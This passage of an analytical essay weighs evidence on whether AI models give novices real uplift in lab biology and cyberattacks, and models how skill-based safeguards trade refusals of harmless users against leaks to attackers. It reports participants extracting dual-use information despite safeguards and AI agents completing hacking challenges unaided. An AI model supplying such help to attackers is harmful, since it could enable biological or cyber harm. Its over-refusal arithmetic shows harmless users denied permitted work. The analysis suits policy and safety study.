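The researchers chose the size of the trial expecting about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks, far more than did. They calculated that, at the success rate they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. So the result is good evidence against an enormous effect, but weak evidence against a doubling. If the internet group's rate is typical, novices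 with AI would succeed only about 17 per cent of the time even with an effect at the top of the interval.

The secondary results were somewhat more favourable to the models. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant when the researchers counted everyone. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, a significant difference. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner and with fewer attempts.

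Hong and colleagues then divided the tasks after the first into 22 steps. More people in the AI group than in the internet group completed each step, except the last one in assembling the DNA. In an analysis that pooled all the tasks, the AI group's estimated success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times the internet group's, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The team designed that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered outcome. Still, the direction is consistent, and the models seem to have helped people get started and get further, without visibly increasing the number who completed the whole sequence.

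The internet group's results may matter as much as the comparison between groups. Five people with almost no laboratory experience completed all three core tasks using only public sources, and more than half of the group learned to keep cells alive. Growing cells was expected to be hard for novices because it requires sterile technique and the ability to judge by eye whether cells are healthy. These results are some of the evidence against the premise that causing serious harm takes skill that people can't get from public information, although the numbers were small and the work was harmless.

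The trial was also easier than a real project in some respects, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not require participants to join their results into one continuous project. However, participants could not ask an experienced person for help, study at home or continue after eight weeks, which made the work harder.

In an essay for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's researchers wrote that the result surprised most specialists and skilled forecasters. Their survey predictions had averaged 12 per cent success for the internet group and 27 per cent for the AI group. Several lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat afterwards. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also reports that if a future repeat found that AI multiplied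 novices' success by five, they would associate that with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They evidently expected other obstacles to keep the risk from rising as much as novices' success.

### Written tests and work at the bench

Models of the same generation looked far more capable on written tests. Each practical question in the Virology Capabilities Test requires the test-taker to select all the correct statements from a list. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions from their own specialties.

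High scores on this test show that a model has knowledge an attacker might want. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. Beam's developers used only the text-only questions. They left out the 172 of 279 that need images, though a novice at the bench often has to judge by looking.

Testing a model alone also leaves out the person using it. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) therefore gave novices biology problems to work on with and without AI. Over two months, ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, alternating between using AI and working without it. Another 47, with technical backgrounds and some programming experience, typically did one longer computing task each, either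 with AI or without. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about a tenth of the participants also used Claude Opus 4.

Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts with only the internet on three of the four tests with expert scores. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information from the models despite the safeguards.

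The size of this effect is less certain than the interval suggests. Only ten people answered the written questions, and everyone knew which condition they were in. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had ample time. A few participants found some of the test questions online. But a fourfold effect is too large for these weaknesses to explain easily, and the models largely overlapped with those in the laboratory trial. The difference between the two studies is therefore probably due more to the kind of work participants did than to the models they used.

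Planning on a computer ends in an answer, which the model can often produce itself. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often did better than novices who used them, and in those cases the novices would have done better to copy the model's answer. Copying isn't enough in lab work, because the novice still has to carry out the procedure on living cells.

Experts who write test questions about failed experiments have already noticed what matters and described it in the right terms. A novice whose virus culture has failed may see only that the cells look odd. Hong and colleagues suggest that this explains part of the gap between test scores and the trial results, because novices may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image, and people in that group who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

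In bench work, the novice has to act on the advice, and text is a poor way to teach movement. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single model. The AI group became less convinced between the second week and the eighth that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

Poor manual skill was only part of why the novices failed. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, written for SecureBio and RAND, a policy research institute, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. They looked at the DNA assembly task, which begins with choosing pieces and a method, a step participants could do entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials appeared to have chosen correctly. Only 12 went on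 to succeed, so most seemed to have failed during the hands-on lab work.

The notebooks showed a different problem. Many people had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces and four more used an unsuitable method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 per cent) succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice.

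As a rough estimate, if all 60 people had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41 per cent rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. Bench work would still have stopped more than half of them. The estimate may be too high, since the people who chose well may also have been more careful at the bench, as Rodriguez and colleagues partly acknowledge. It also applies to only one of the three core tasks. Even so, some of what looked like a lack of tacit knowledge was a lack of correct information, which later models could supply without teaching anyone manual skill.

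### The dispute over the barrier

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that AI would not make biological weapons easy to produce even if models made no mistakes. She says that a protocol never records everything its authors know, and that nobody can use one unchanged in a different place. Water, equipment, materials and staff skills differ between laboratories, so each user has to adapt the instructions by experiment. A model's advice is still only written information. A novice lacks the skill to carry it out and the judgement to adjust it, and cannot tell good advice from bad.

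She also objects to treating tacit knowledge as a collection of tips that better software could write down. Some of it is unconscious, and people pass it on only by working side by side for a long time. Some belongs to teams and disappears when they break up, and some lies in how an organisation arranges its work. Covert programmes struggle to build this knowledge because secrecy hinders learning. She points out that studies of AI concentrate on making a biological agent, which is only the beginning of making a weapon.

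By contrast, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in a RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, that safety assessments exaggerate the importance of hands-on, or tacit, knowledge and so create a false sense of security. They identify elements that successful technical projects share, and argue that models can describe them in words. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They also questioned three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) about producing a live virus, and judged the guidance accurate. They concluded that models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons.

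The bomb-maker is a weak example for biology. Danzig and Bleek both think chemistry depends less on hands-on knowledge than work with living organisms does. Bleek also mentions that the manifesto of a Norwegian terrorist, evidently the same man, advocated biological weapons, and that no evidence has emerged that he became able to make them. Nobody knows how hard he tried, but his success with explosives does not show that he could have succeeded with a pathogen.

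The conversations with models are better evidence, but the two researchers who had them could recognise a good answer and ask for a better one. In the 2025 trial, novices with newer models received a lot of wrong advice about assembling DNA and failed to notice. That result supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument that novices cannot judge what a model tells them. This argument is the part of her case most likely to weaken, because novices have less need to detect errors as errors become rare.

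Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement takes years to acquire, but they deny that it is always necessary. They say that critics bundle easy skills with hard ones, which makes the whole barrier look higher than it is. Their own estimates of how long the skills take to learn, based on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, vary widely:

| Laboratory skill | Time a beginner needs |
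|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local equipment and conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues estimate that adaptation to local conditions takes months to years, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says every project needs this work. They disagree about whether a dangerous outcome requires it. Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest route to harm needs only foundational skills, for which instructions are plentiful and many procedures tolerate mistakes. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would reply that making an agent is not the same as making a working weapon.

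The laboratory trial supports part of each position. More than half of the internet group learned to keep cells alive within eight weeks, as Jia and colleagues' estimates would suggest. But about 94 per cent of all participants failed to complete the core sequence, even though they were given materials and equipment. Participants did not have to scale up, store or spread anything, so the trial cannot test the claim that the later stages are harder.

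Jia and colleagues also note that basic laboratory skill has become common. US institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students compete each year in iGEM, a competition to engineer biological systems. People with such training already have much of the hands-on skill that novices lack, whatever an AI company withholds. If even a few of these graduates intended harm, a safeguard that relied on inexperience would not stop them. Developers already count working scientists among the users who concern them.

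Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants governments to make expertise harder to assemble, through export controls and inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. She thinks regulation of new technology should wait for evidence of how scientists actually use it. The METR essay recommends that companies develop safeguards before a trial shows they need them, because good ones take months to build. Anthropic restricted almost all biology questions in Fable 5 without waiting for such a trial. The two recommendations are compatible, but they place the burden of proof differently. Waiting is reasonable if the barrier falls slowly and someone keeps measuring it. But the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to prepare and run, and the companies released four new leading models during the study itself.

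### Newer models and automated laboratories

All of the results with novices come from 2025 models, and Brent and McKelvey's come from 2024 models. By late 2026 all of these models were several generations old. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the consequential mistakes that had misled participants in the trial. The newer models also handled vague or badly worded questions much better, which should help novices more than experts. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that future trials could find greater uplift, but they tested the models' advice, not people doing lab work.

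Developers have begun to test skills closer to everyday laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks, published in November 2026, in which models interpret raw data from routine experiments. Such data are often ambiguous or contradictory, unlike the tidy images in scientific papers. The company reports that GPT-6 Astra improves on GPT-5.6 Sol, but that the models still fall short in some areas. A model that reads messy results well could make up for a novice's not knowing which details to mention, provided the novice uploads the results.

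A model might also carry out the work itself. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes a description of a test of how much of a laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could complete on its own. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. The test is therefore closer to Zhang and colleagues' computer tasks than to the 2025 trial, and a good score would not show that a model can overcome the physical difficulties of laboratory work.

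Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have built AutoDNA, a laboratory system in which AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and direct the instruments that perform them. Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that the system still uses a lot of human skill. People built and configured the laboratory, prepared the materials and dealt with some equipment failures. The demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, not living cells or animals, and the scientists did not test whether novices could use the system for anything dangerous.

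However, the people who ask for the experiments do not need that skill themselves, because the builders use it on their behalf, as the Soviet designers did when they travelled to Kazakhstan. This differs from putting know-how into words, which MacKenzie and Spinardi thought might be impossible for some of it.

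## Whether computer attackers still need skill

People who use an automated laboratory rely on skill its builders put into it. Relying on other people's skill in this way has been normal in computer security for decades, because the work takes place entirely on computers. An expert who discovers how to break into one kind of system can write a program that does it, and anyone with a copy can run it. The program may work at once on every machine with the same flaw.

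Feedback is also faster in computing than in biology. A novice growing cells may wait days to learn that something went wrong, while a faulty program often fails within seconds and produces an error message that the novice can show to a chatbot. The novice can then easily try again on a practice machine. As in the earlier example of a 20-step project, retries can make up for missing skill when failures are easy to notice. Failures are much easier to notice in computing than in biology, although a failed attempt on a real network can alert its defenders.

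An AI system can also do digital work itself, without relying on a person's manual skill. Safeguards that depend on attackers lacking skill are therefore likely to fail first in computer security, but a failure there is only weak evidence that novices could succeed in a laboratory.

### Skill and ability

Security professionals mockingly call attackers who rely on tools they could not have written "script kiddies". Such attackers were a problem before AI. In Communications of the ACM's *AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks*, Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig names the groups Lapsus$ and Killnet as successful examples, with members who were young, less knowledgeable or both.

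In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, the security expert Bruce Schneier distinguishes skill, which is roughly what a person knows how to do, from ability, which is what the person can get done with the tools available. The two were the same for most of history, but computers let people have the ability without the skill. His example is script kiddies, who carry out attacks with tools that other people wrote. In 1998, seven members of a hacker group called L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Schneier thinks this was partly bravado, but at the time an attacker did need skill to do serious damage. As ready-made tools spread, the number of potential attackers grew, and he expects AI to increase it much faster.

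A safeguard that relies on attackers lacking skill works only while the ability to attack requires skill. Schneier thinks separating the two is dangerous because the long training that builds skill also teaches a moral code. He credits this training for the fact that very few doctors poison anyone and very few engineers destroy bridges, though many know how. Amodei instead thinks people with murderous motives seldom have the discipline to finish such training. Neither essay tests its explanation, but an attacker who gets the ability from a tool has not been taught the moral code or needed the discipline to finish the training.

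In 2025, Ersin Uzun of the Rochester Institute of Technology told Communications of the ACM that attacks on industrial control systems, which run equipment such as power plants, require deep knowledge of the particular site that AI tools alone might not have. This resembles Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point that instructions never fit a new laboratory exactly. But an AI agent inside a computer network can explore it on its own.

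### Experiments with novices

Che, Poveda and colleagues, in *Script Kiddie Uplift*, measured how much AI-written code helps unskilled attackers. They designed eight tasks that such an attacker might realistically attempt, divided each into steps, and had experts confirm that the steps were feasible. They then tested ten models from four families. The models seldom refused, and most produced complete, working code.

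In the human part of the study, 38 novices made 101 attempts at the tasks. Those with AI-written code got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 0.16 to 1.71). They also completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks.

A second analysis estimated the effect for each task and then combined the results. The estimated chance that a randomly chosen person with the code would do better than a randomly chosen person without it was 59 per cent, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. The interval ran from 46 to 72 per cent, so the result was not statistically significant, which Che and colleagues attribute to having only eight tasks. Both analyses suggest that the code helps, but the benefit could be small, and someone who gets one step further into an attack may still fail to complete it.

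The weaker participants gained the most. Among people who completed tasks both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47 per cent of the gap between themselves and the top performers. Some of this could be chance, since people who do unusually badly once tend to do better the next time. If the pattern is real, AI gives the most help to the people a skill gate is supposed to stop.

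RAND ran a larger trial for the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes how 157 participants tried to break into deliberately vulnerable systems between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which were also used in the biology trial. The exercises included three complete attacks of increasing difficulty.

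Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds, but most of the trial's estimates of uplift were not statistically significant. Novices gained most on the opening questions, perhaps because the chatbot taught them the basics or gave them confidence to continue. Safeguards may have lowered the results, since half of the people with AI met at least one refusal, and 40 per cent of those needed three or more follow-up messages. The biology trial had used models without safety classifiers, so the two trials measured slightly different things.

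These findings were out of date within months. In June, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) described a test of Claude Code, an agent that can write programs, run them and act on the results, on the same challenges. The agent used Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, both publicly available in April. It solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful security knowledge in their instructions and intervened only to deal with programs that had stopped responding.

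In the trial, participants had to understand the chatbot's advice and carry it out correctly over up to eight hours. The agent did all of that itself, which removed the complexity barrier for these tasks. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do what nearly all their participants had failed to do. They did not repeat the trial with novices, but their inference is fairly safe because the agent needed so little from its user. It is less clear how the agent would do against a real organisation, because the practice systems had no defenders to notice an intrusion and respond.

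### Real attacks by lone operators

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its cyber cases involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious activity of this kind on its more capable Fable and Mythos models.

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist working alone targeted European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their suppliers. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the activist had broken into at least 14 of them. The activist also built a search service, with tens of millions of records, where anyone could look up people linked to a political movement.

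Anthropic discusses this case alongside two others. In one, a group of criminals stole customer data for extortion. The other was an espionage operation that Anthropic links to the Russian state. All three campaigns targeted many victims at once, and Anthropic judges that each would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. Some of the criminals completed a breach within hours. They often did not understand the systems they had entered and left the details to the AI. Schneier describes this gap between skill and ability.

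Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers", but its cases are better evidence that AI replaces labour than that it replaces skill. A person who can direct a month-long campaign against dozens of organisations may already have been a capable hacker. A Chinese-speaking group that targeted about 50 organisations included two undergraduates, but this is weak evidence about what novices can do, because both were studying computing and one had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive operations. People also still chose the targets and decided how to profit from what they stole. In several of the most serious cases, a human directed every step.

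Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm people caused with AI than they would have caused without it, and considers the speed, scale and depth of an operation. The usual definition concerns what a person can achieve. Anthropic's version is harder to measure than uplift in a trial because nobody can observe the same campaign without AI. Anthropic has to judge what the attackers would otherwise have managed, largely from what similar operations used to require. Even a good estimate would not show how much harm Anthropic could have prevented by refusing to help, since some of these attackers could have switched to another company's model.

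Anthropic calls these cases the "most notable and novel" activity it has identified, and warns that they are not typical. They can show that one person is able to run a campaign of this size, but not how many people do so, what share of attackers lack skill, or whether that share is growing. Such a selection is unlikely to include unskilled attackers who got nowhere, and would not include attackers who escaped detection or used a model that Anthropic does not run.

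### Sophistication as evidence about the attacker

Anthropic also reports that investigators can no longer infer who is behind an attack from its sophistication. That inference used to be reasonable because an operation with custom-built tools that ran smoothly against many victims had probably needed a skilled team, and few groups other than governments could pay for one.

Suppose investigators see equal numbers of operations by states and by lone individuals, and that 90 per cent of the state operations look sophisticated, compared with 10 per cent of those by individuals. An operation that looks sophisticated then has a 90 per cent chance of belonging to a state. If AI raises the figure for individuals from 10 to 80 per cent and the figure for states stays the same, that chance falls to about 53 per cent, which is little better than a guess.

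A developer monitoring how people use its model might once have assumed that a user who asked crude questions could not do much damage. It might also have taken expert work as a sign that the user was a professional, perhaps one whom a company had hired to test its defences. An agent weakens both inferences because it can produce the same expert work from a beginner's vague instruction as from a specialist's detailed one. Anthropic says that the main difference between criminal and state attackers is now intent. The same reasoning applies to telling attackers from legitimate users, who may give a model identical security tasks.

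Some signs of inexperience remain in the parts of an operation that the AI does not handle. One of the criminals in Anthropic's report ran a large automated operation but left a server address and several access credentials exposed. Such mistakes can help investigators after an attack, but they are much less useful to a safeguard that has to decide whether to answer a request.

A developer whose safeguards rely on attackers lacking skill needs to know whether unskilled attackers are still failing. If anyone can produce an attack that looks expert, the developer cannot tell whether such an attack came from a novice who got past the safeguards or a professional who could always have done it.

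### Attack numbers in autumn 2026

In 2025 the UK government's computer security agency, the National Cyber Security Centre, forecast that AI would almost certainly help attackers exploit known flaws by 2027. It expected this to lead to more attacks on systems without the latest security fixes.

For much of 2026 there was little sign of the predicted increase in attacks. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but that attacks had not yet risen comparably. On 3 November Richard Horne, chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents. Experts had still not seen exploitation increase in line with the number of newly discovered flaws (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months,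 warns cyber chief*, 2026).

Three weeks later the agency announced that the rise had begun. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) dates it to September, which fits the earlier statements if incidents take some weeks to come to light. Organisations in several sectors had reported attacks by people using agent software intended for authorised security testing. According to the agency, as reported in Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), this software works faster and searches more thoroughly than human attackers, learns at once from failures and costs little to run.

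The agency did not think the attacks were novel, since none of the weaknesses were new and the tools gave the AI agents no capability that a typical attacker lacked. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The software is also easy to detect because it produces a lot of conspicuous activity, although the agency warned that later versions might be stealthier.

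This is reassuring for well-run organisations, but less so for those that relied on nobody looking for their mistakes. Finding such mistakes used to take either expertise or a lot of time, which acted as a kind of skill gate. The agency gives the example of a forgotten access key, which might once have gone unnoticed for years and which an attacker can now find in minutes.

The attackers often paired the software with cheap open models, which anyone can download and run, or with model access bought from illegal resellers. Safeguards on a leading company's official service would do little to stop either practice. Schneier had predicted in July that open models would spread among attackers as ready-made hacking tools once did.

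The agency's judgement about novelty may soon be out of date. On 1 December it published another post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), in which it tells organisations that progress in the leading models has changed the risks they face.

Companies in Japan must report leaks of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering them. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) gives the commission's preliminary count of 2,094 incidents between 1 April and 16 October, compared with 1,256 in the entire previous fiscal year. The monthly number stayed below 200 from April to June. It reached 303 in September, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), and companies then reported 830 incidents in the first 16 days of October. The daily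 rate rose from about 10 in September to about 52 in those 16 days.

The increase is too large and sudden to be ordinary variation, but it does not mean there are five times as many attackers. One attack on a cloud provider can affect many companies, and each may file a report. Companies also report a leak when they discover it, which may be long after the attack. But the figures leave out financial and telecommunications companies, so the true total is probably higher. The role of AI is also uncertain, since *Double Trouble* says only that many of the breaches are thought to have involved it.

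Kobie (2026) reports in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* that some security firms cannot keep up with the rise in attacks, while others disagree that the industry lacks capacity.

### More attackers or more attacks from each

A rise in attacks can come from new attackers or from existing attackers doing more. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) combines the two in a measure called volume uplift:

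Volume uplift = (attempts per attacker × number of attackers, with AI) ÷ (attempts per attacker × number of attackers, without AI)

A volume uplift of five could mean five times as many attackers, each as active as before, the same attackers making five times as many attempts, or a combination of the two. The Japanese figures also depend on the share of attempts that succeed and the number of companies affected by each success. All four of these quantities could have changed in October.

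The same paper estimates how AI would change the number of attacks in several imagined scenarios. The largest increases are in phishing (deceptive messages that trick people into giving access) by the least capable attackers, and in data theft by attackers one level above them. The estimated number of espionage attacks by the most capable groups falls. These results come from a model, not observations, but they suggest that AI increases the number of attacks most at the lower end of the skill range.

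If attackers became more capable, those who used to choose small victims could successfully target larger and perhaps better-defended ones, which the paper calls target uplift. The British agency's account gives little sign of this for autumn 2026, because good practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks. Anthropic's cases include large victims, among them an airline and an energy company. But a large organisation can have an ordinary weakness, and Anthropic says that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique.

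The best-supported explanation is that each attacker now does more. Anthropic describes individuals handling dozens of victims in parallel, and the British agency emphasises speed and cost. New attackers have probably joined them, since the RAND tests suggest that people without expertise can now complete attacks that almost everyone failed to complete a year earlier. But nobody has counted the newcomers, and counting them is harder now that an attack's sophistication is no longer a clue to the attacker's skill. Police records of who carried out the attacks would be better evidence, though they will take years to accumulate.

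If most of the increase comes from novices, then safeguards that rely on attackers lacking skill used to stop these people and no longer do. If it comes from experienced criminals who have become more productive, such safeguards would never have stopped them, because they lacked time and staff rather than skill. Withholding explanations from these criminals achieves little when the model will do the work for them.

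## What happens when benign and malicious abilities overlap

A gate can separate harmless users from attackers only if the two groups differ in what it measures. Overlap is the extent to which they score the same on that measure. If a student and a would-be attacker are equally unskilled, a skill gate treats them alike. The worked examples use simple arithmetic to show how much overlap matters. Their numbers are invented, so they illustrate how the quantities are related but don't estimate the real risk.

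### How a gain in skill multiplies the number of capable people

Suppose skill at some task follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About two-thirds of people then have a skill between -1 and 1. If the task needs a skill of at least 3, about 0.135 per cent of people can do it, or 1,350 in a million.

If AI adds 1 unit to everyone's skill, anyone who started at 2 or above can do the task. That is 2.3 per cent of people, about 17 times as many as without AI. If AI adds 2 units, anyone who started at 1 or above can do it, which is 15.9 per cent of people, or about 118 times as many as without it. The number of capable people grows so fast because a bell curve has very few people at its edge and many more towards the middle.

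The multiplier depends heavily on how hard the task is. Two extra units of skill would multiply the number of capable people by about 720 if the task needed a skill of 4, but only by about 5 if it needed a skill of 1. Real skill probably doesn't follow a neat bell curve either, because professional training produces a separate cluster of far more skilled people. So the example supports the general point that a modest gain in skill can greatly increase a small group, but it can't be used to forecast the size of the increase.

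AI gives the same help to harmless people. Suppose that 10 of the million people intend harm and that their skill is distributed like everyone else's. Without AI, there is roughly a 1 in 75 chance that at least one of them can do the task. If AI adds 2 units of skill, the expected number who can is 1.6. A developer that withholds this help brings the risk back down, but about 157,000 harmless people also lose the ability. That is 100,000 harmless people for each malicious one, the same ratio as in the population. The loss doesn't matter if the task has no legitimate use, but if the task is growing a virus in cultured cells, the people who lose the ability include students and vaccine researchers.

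The example also assumes that everyone gains equally, which is unlikely. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of biological risks, lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, and still lack expertise and practical ability. Organised groups can do more with the same information by pooling their skills and equipment. The review recommends that developers report uplift separately by type of user and level of expertise.

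The number of people who become capable depends on how much those just short of the required skill improve. Complete beginners may improve a lot without any of them reaching it. Something like this may have happened in the 2025 laboratory trial, where novices with AI completed more of the individual steps but were no more likely to complete the whole sequence.

People may also attempt tasks that are still beyond them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) models computer attacks in tiers of difficulty. In the lower tiers, AI increases both the number of attacks and the share that succeed. In the top tiers, AI leads less skilled attackers to try the hardest targets, and most of them fail, so new attempts succeed less often than those of established attackers. These are modelling assumptions rather than observations, but they show why attempts can rise faster than successful attacks.

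### A gate as a test with a threshold

A second example can show how well a gate separates benign users from malicious ones. Any gate is in effect a test that scores each user on skill, the wording of a request, credentials or something else, and lets through everyone above a threshold.

Suppose benign and malicious users' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, and the benign average is *d* standard deviations above the malicious average. The curves overlap less as *d* grows, and they are identical when *d* is 0.

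Suppose also that the developer will accept a leak rate of 5 per cent. It must then set the threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the malicious average, because 5 per cent of a bell curve lies above that point. The pass rate is the share of benign users above the same threshold:

Pass rate = Φ(*d* − 1.645)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*. When *d* is 3, the pass rate is Φ(1.355), or about 91 per cent.

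The number of people affected also depends on the base rate, the share of all users who are malicious. Suppose 1 user in 100,000 is malicious. When *d* is 3, the gate refuses about 8,770 of the 99,999 benign users and has a 95 per cent chance of stopping the malicious one. Dividing 8,770 by 0.95 gives about 9,200 benign users refused for each malicious user stopped.

| Distance between the groups (*d*) | Pass rate at a 5% leak rate | Benign users refused for each malicious user stopped |
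|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91% | 9,200 |
| 2 | 64% | 38,000 |
| 1 | 26% | 78,000 |
| 0 | 5% | 100,000 |

Even the best gate in the table refuses thousands of harmless users for each attacker it stops, because harmless users are so much more numerous. A gate would need a *d* of nearly 6 to refuse only one harmless user per attacker stopped. Moving the threshold helps only a little. At a *d* of 1, accepting a leak rate of 20 per cent would raise the pass rate for harmless users from 26 to 56 per cent, so the gate would still refuse nearly half of them.

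When *d* is 0, the gate does no better than refusing 95 per cent of users at random. A developer that can't tell the groups apart may reasonably withhold an ability from everyone, much as Anthropic did with biology when it launched Fable 5.

Nobody knows the base rate of biological misuse. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* describes a Swiss project that brought together people from more than 30 academic institutes. Only one participant reported involvement in a case of suspected deliberate misuse of biological material, and another had declined an international collaboration because of a risk of misuse. Most thought the risk was very low compared with other criminal or terrorist threats. Their experience suggests that few working scientists are malicious, but some misuse may have gone unnoticed, and the users of a public chatbot are a different population.

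The base rate affects the last column of the table but not the pass rate. For each malicious user stopped, the gate with a *d* of 3 would refuse only about 92 benign users if 1 user in 1,000 were malicious, but about 920,000 if 1 in 10 million were.

Measurements of real models give a rough idea of *d*. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports how often five models refused to work with 100 stand-ins for toxins and 100 harmless stand-ins. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 71 of the toxin stand-ins and 18 of the harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 57 and 37, and the other three models refused none. If the stand-ins had been users, these results would correspond to a *d* of about 1.5 for Opus 4.8 and 0.5 for Sonnet 5. A gate that separated users as well as Opus 4.8 separated the stand-ins, but let through only 5 per cent of malicious users, would let through about 43 per cent of benign users.

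The comparison is imprecise because a harmless scientist may work with toxins and an attacker may ask harmless questions. Harmless and malicious users could therefore overlap more than these requests do.

### Severity, repeated attempts and faked signals

The threshold model counts every refusal and every leak equally, although the harm they cause can differ enormously. Suppose each refusal costs a harmless user $10 in lost time. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the gate with a *d* of 3 costs about $92,000 for each malicious user it stops, and the gate with a *d* of 1 about $780,000. Either gate is worthwhile if the average malicious user it stops would otherwise have caused more damage than the gate's cost per malicious user stopped.

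If an attack could start a pandemic, even a small chance that it succeeds might justify the worse gate. For petty fraud, neither gate would be worth the cost. The average has to include the many malicious users who would have failed anyway, which makes the gates look less valuable. The cost of a refusal also varies, and one that delays a vaccine project could cost far more than $10.

The model also allows each user only one attempt. If a malicious user has an independent 5 per cent chance of getting through on each attempt, 14 attempts make at least one success more likely than not. If the gate measures something that stays the same, such as a professional licence, further attempts achieve nothing. Most safeguards on AI models probably fall between these two cases. Harmless users can also try again, and with a pass rate of 26 per cent per attempt, about 59 per cent of them would get through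 within three. But a person with a serious plan may keep trying for longer than a student with a passing question.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a way to estimate risk from the time people spend evading safeguards. It assumes that novices would make the same requests in the same order as they would with an unprotected model, but would spend more time on each. If evading the safeguards takes more time than the model's help saves, the model gives novices no advantage, even if every request eventually succeeds. This estimate applies less well to malicious experts, who may need only one or two answers.

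Attackers can also raise their scores. If malicious users learn to imitate benign ones well enough to gain 2 standard deviations on a gate with a *d* of 3, the leak rate rises from 5 to about 64 per cent. Raising the threshold to bring the leak rate back to 5 per cent lowers the pass rate for harmless users from 91 to 26 per cent. Skill is harder to fake than a stated purpose, but an attacker can get help from an accomplice or another AI system.

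### Novices refused and experts admitted

A skill gate can't distinguish benign users from malicious users with the same skill, so it refuses benign novices along with the malicious novices it is meant to stop, and admits malicious experts along with the professionals it is meant to serve. A stricter gate refuses more benign people long before it stops a malicious expert.

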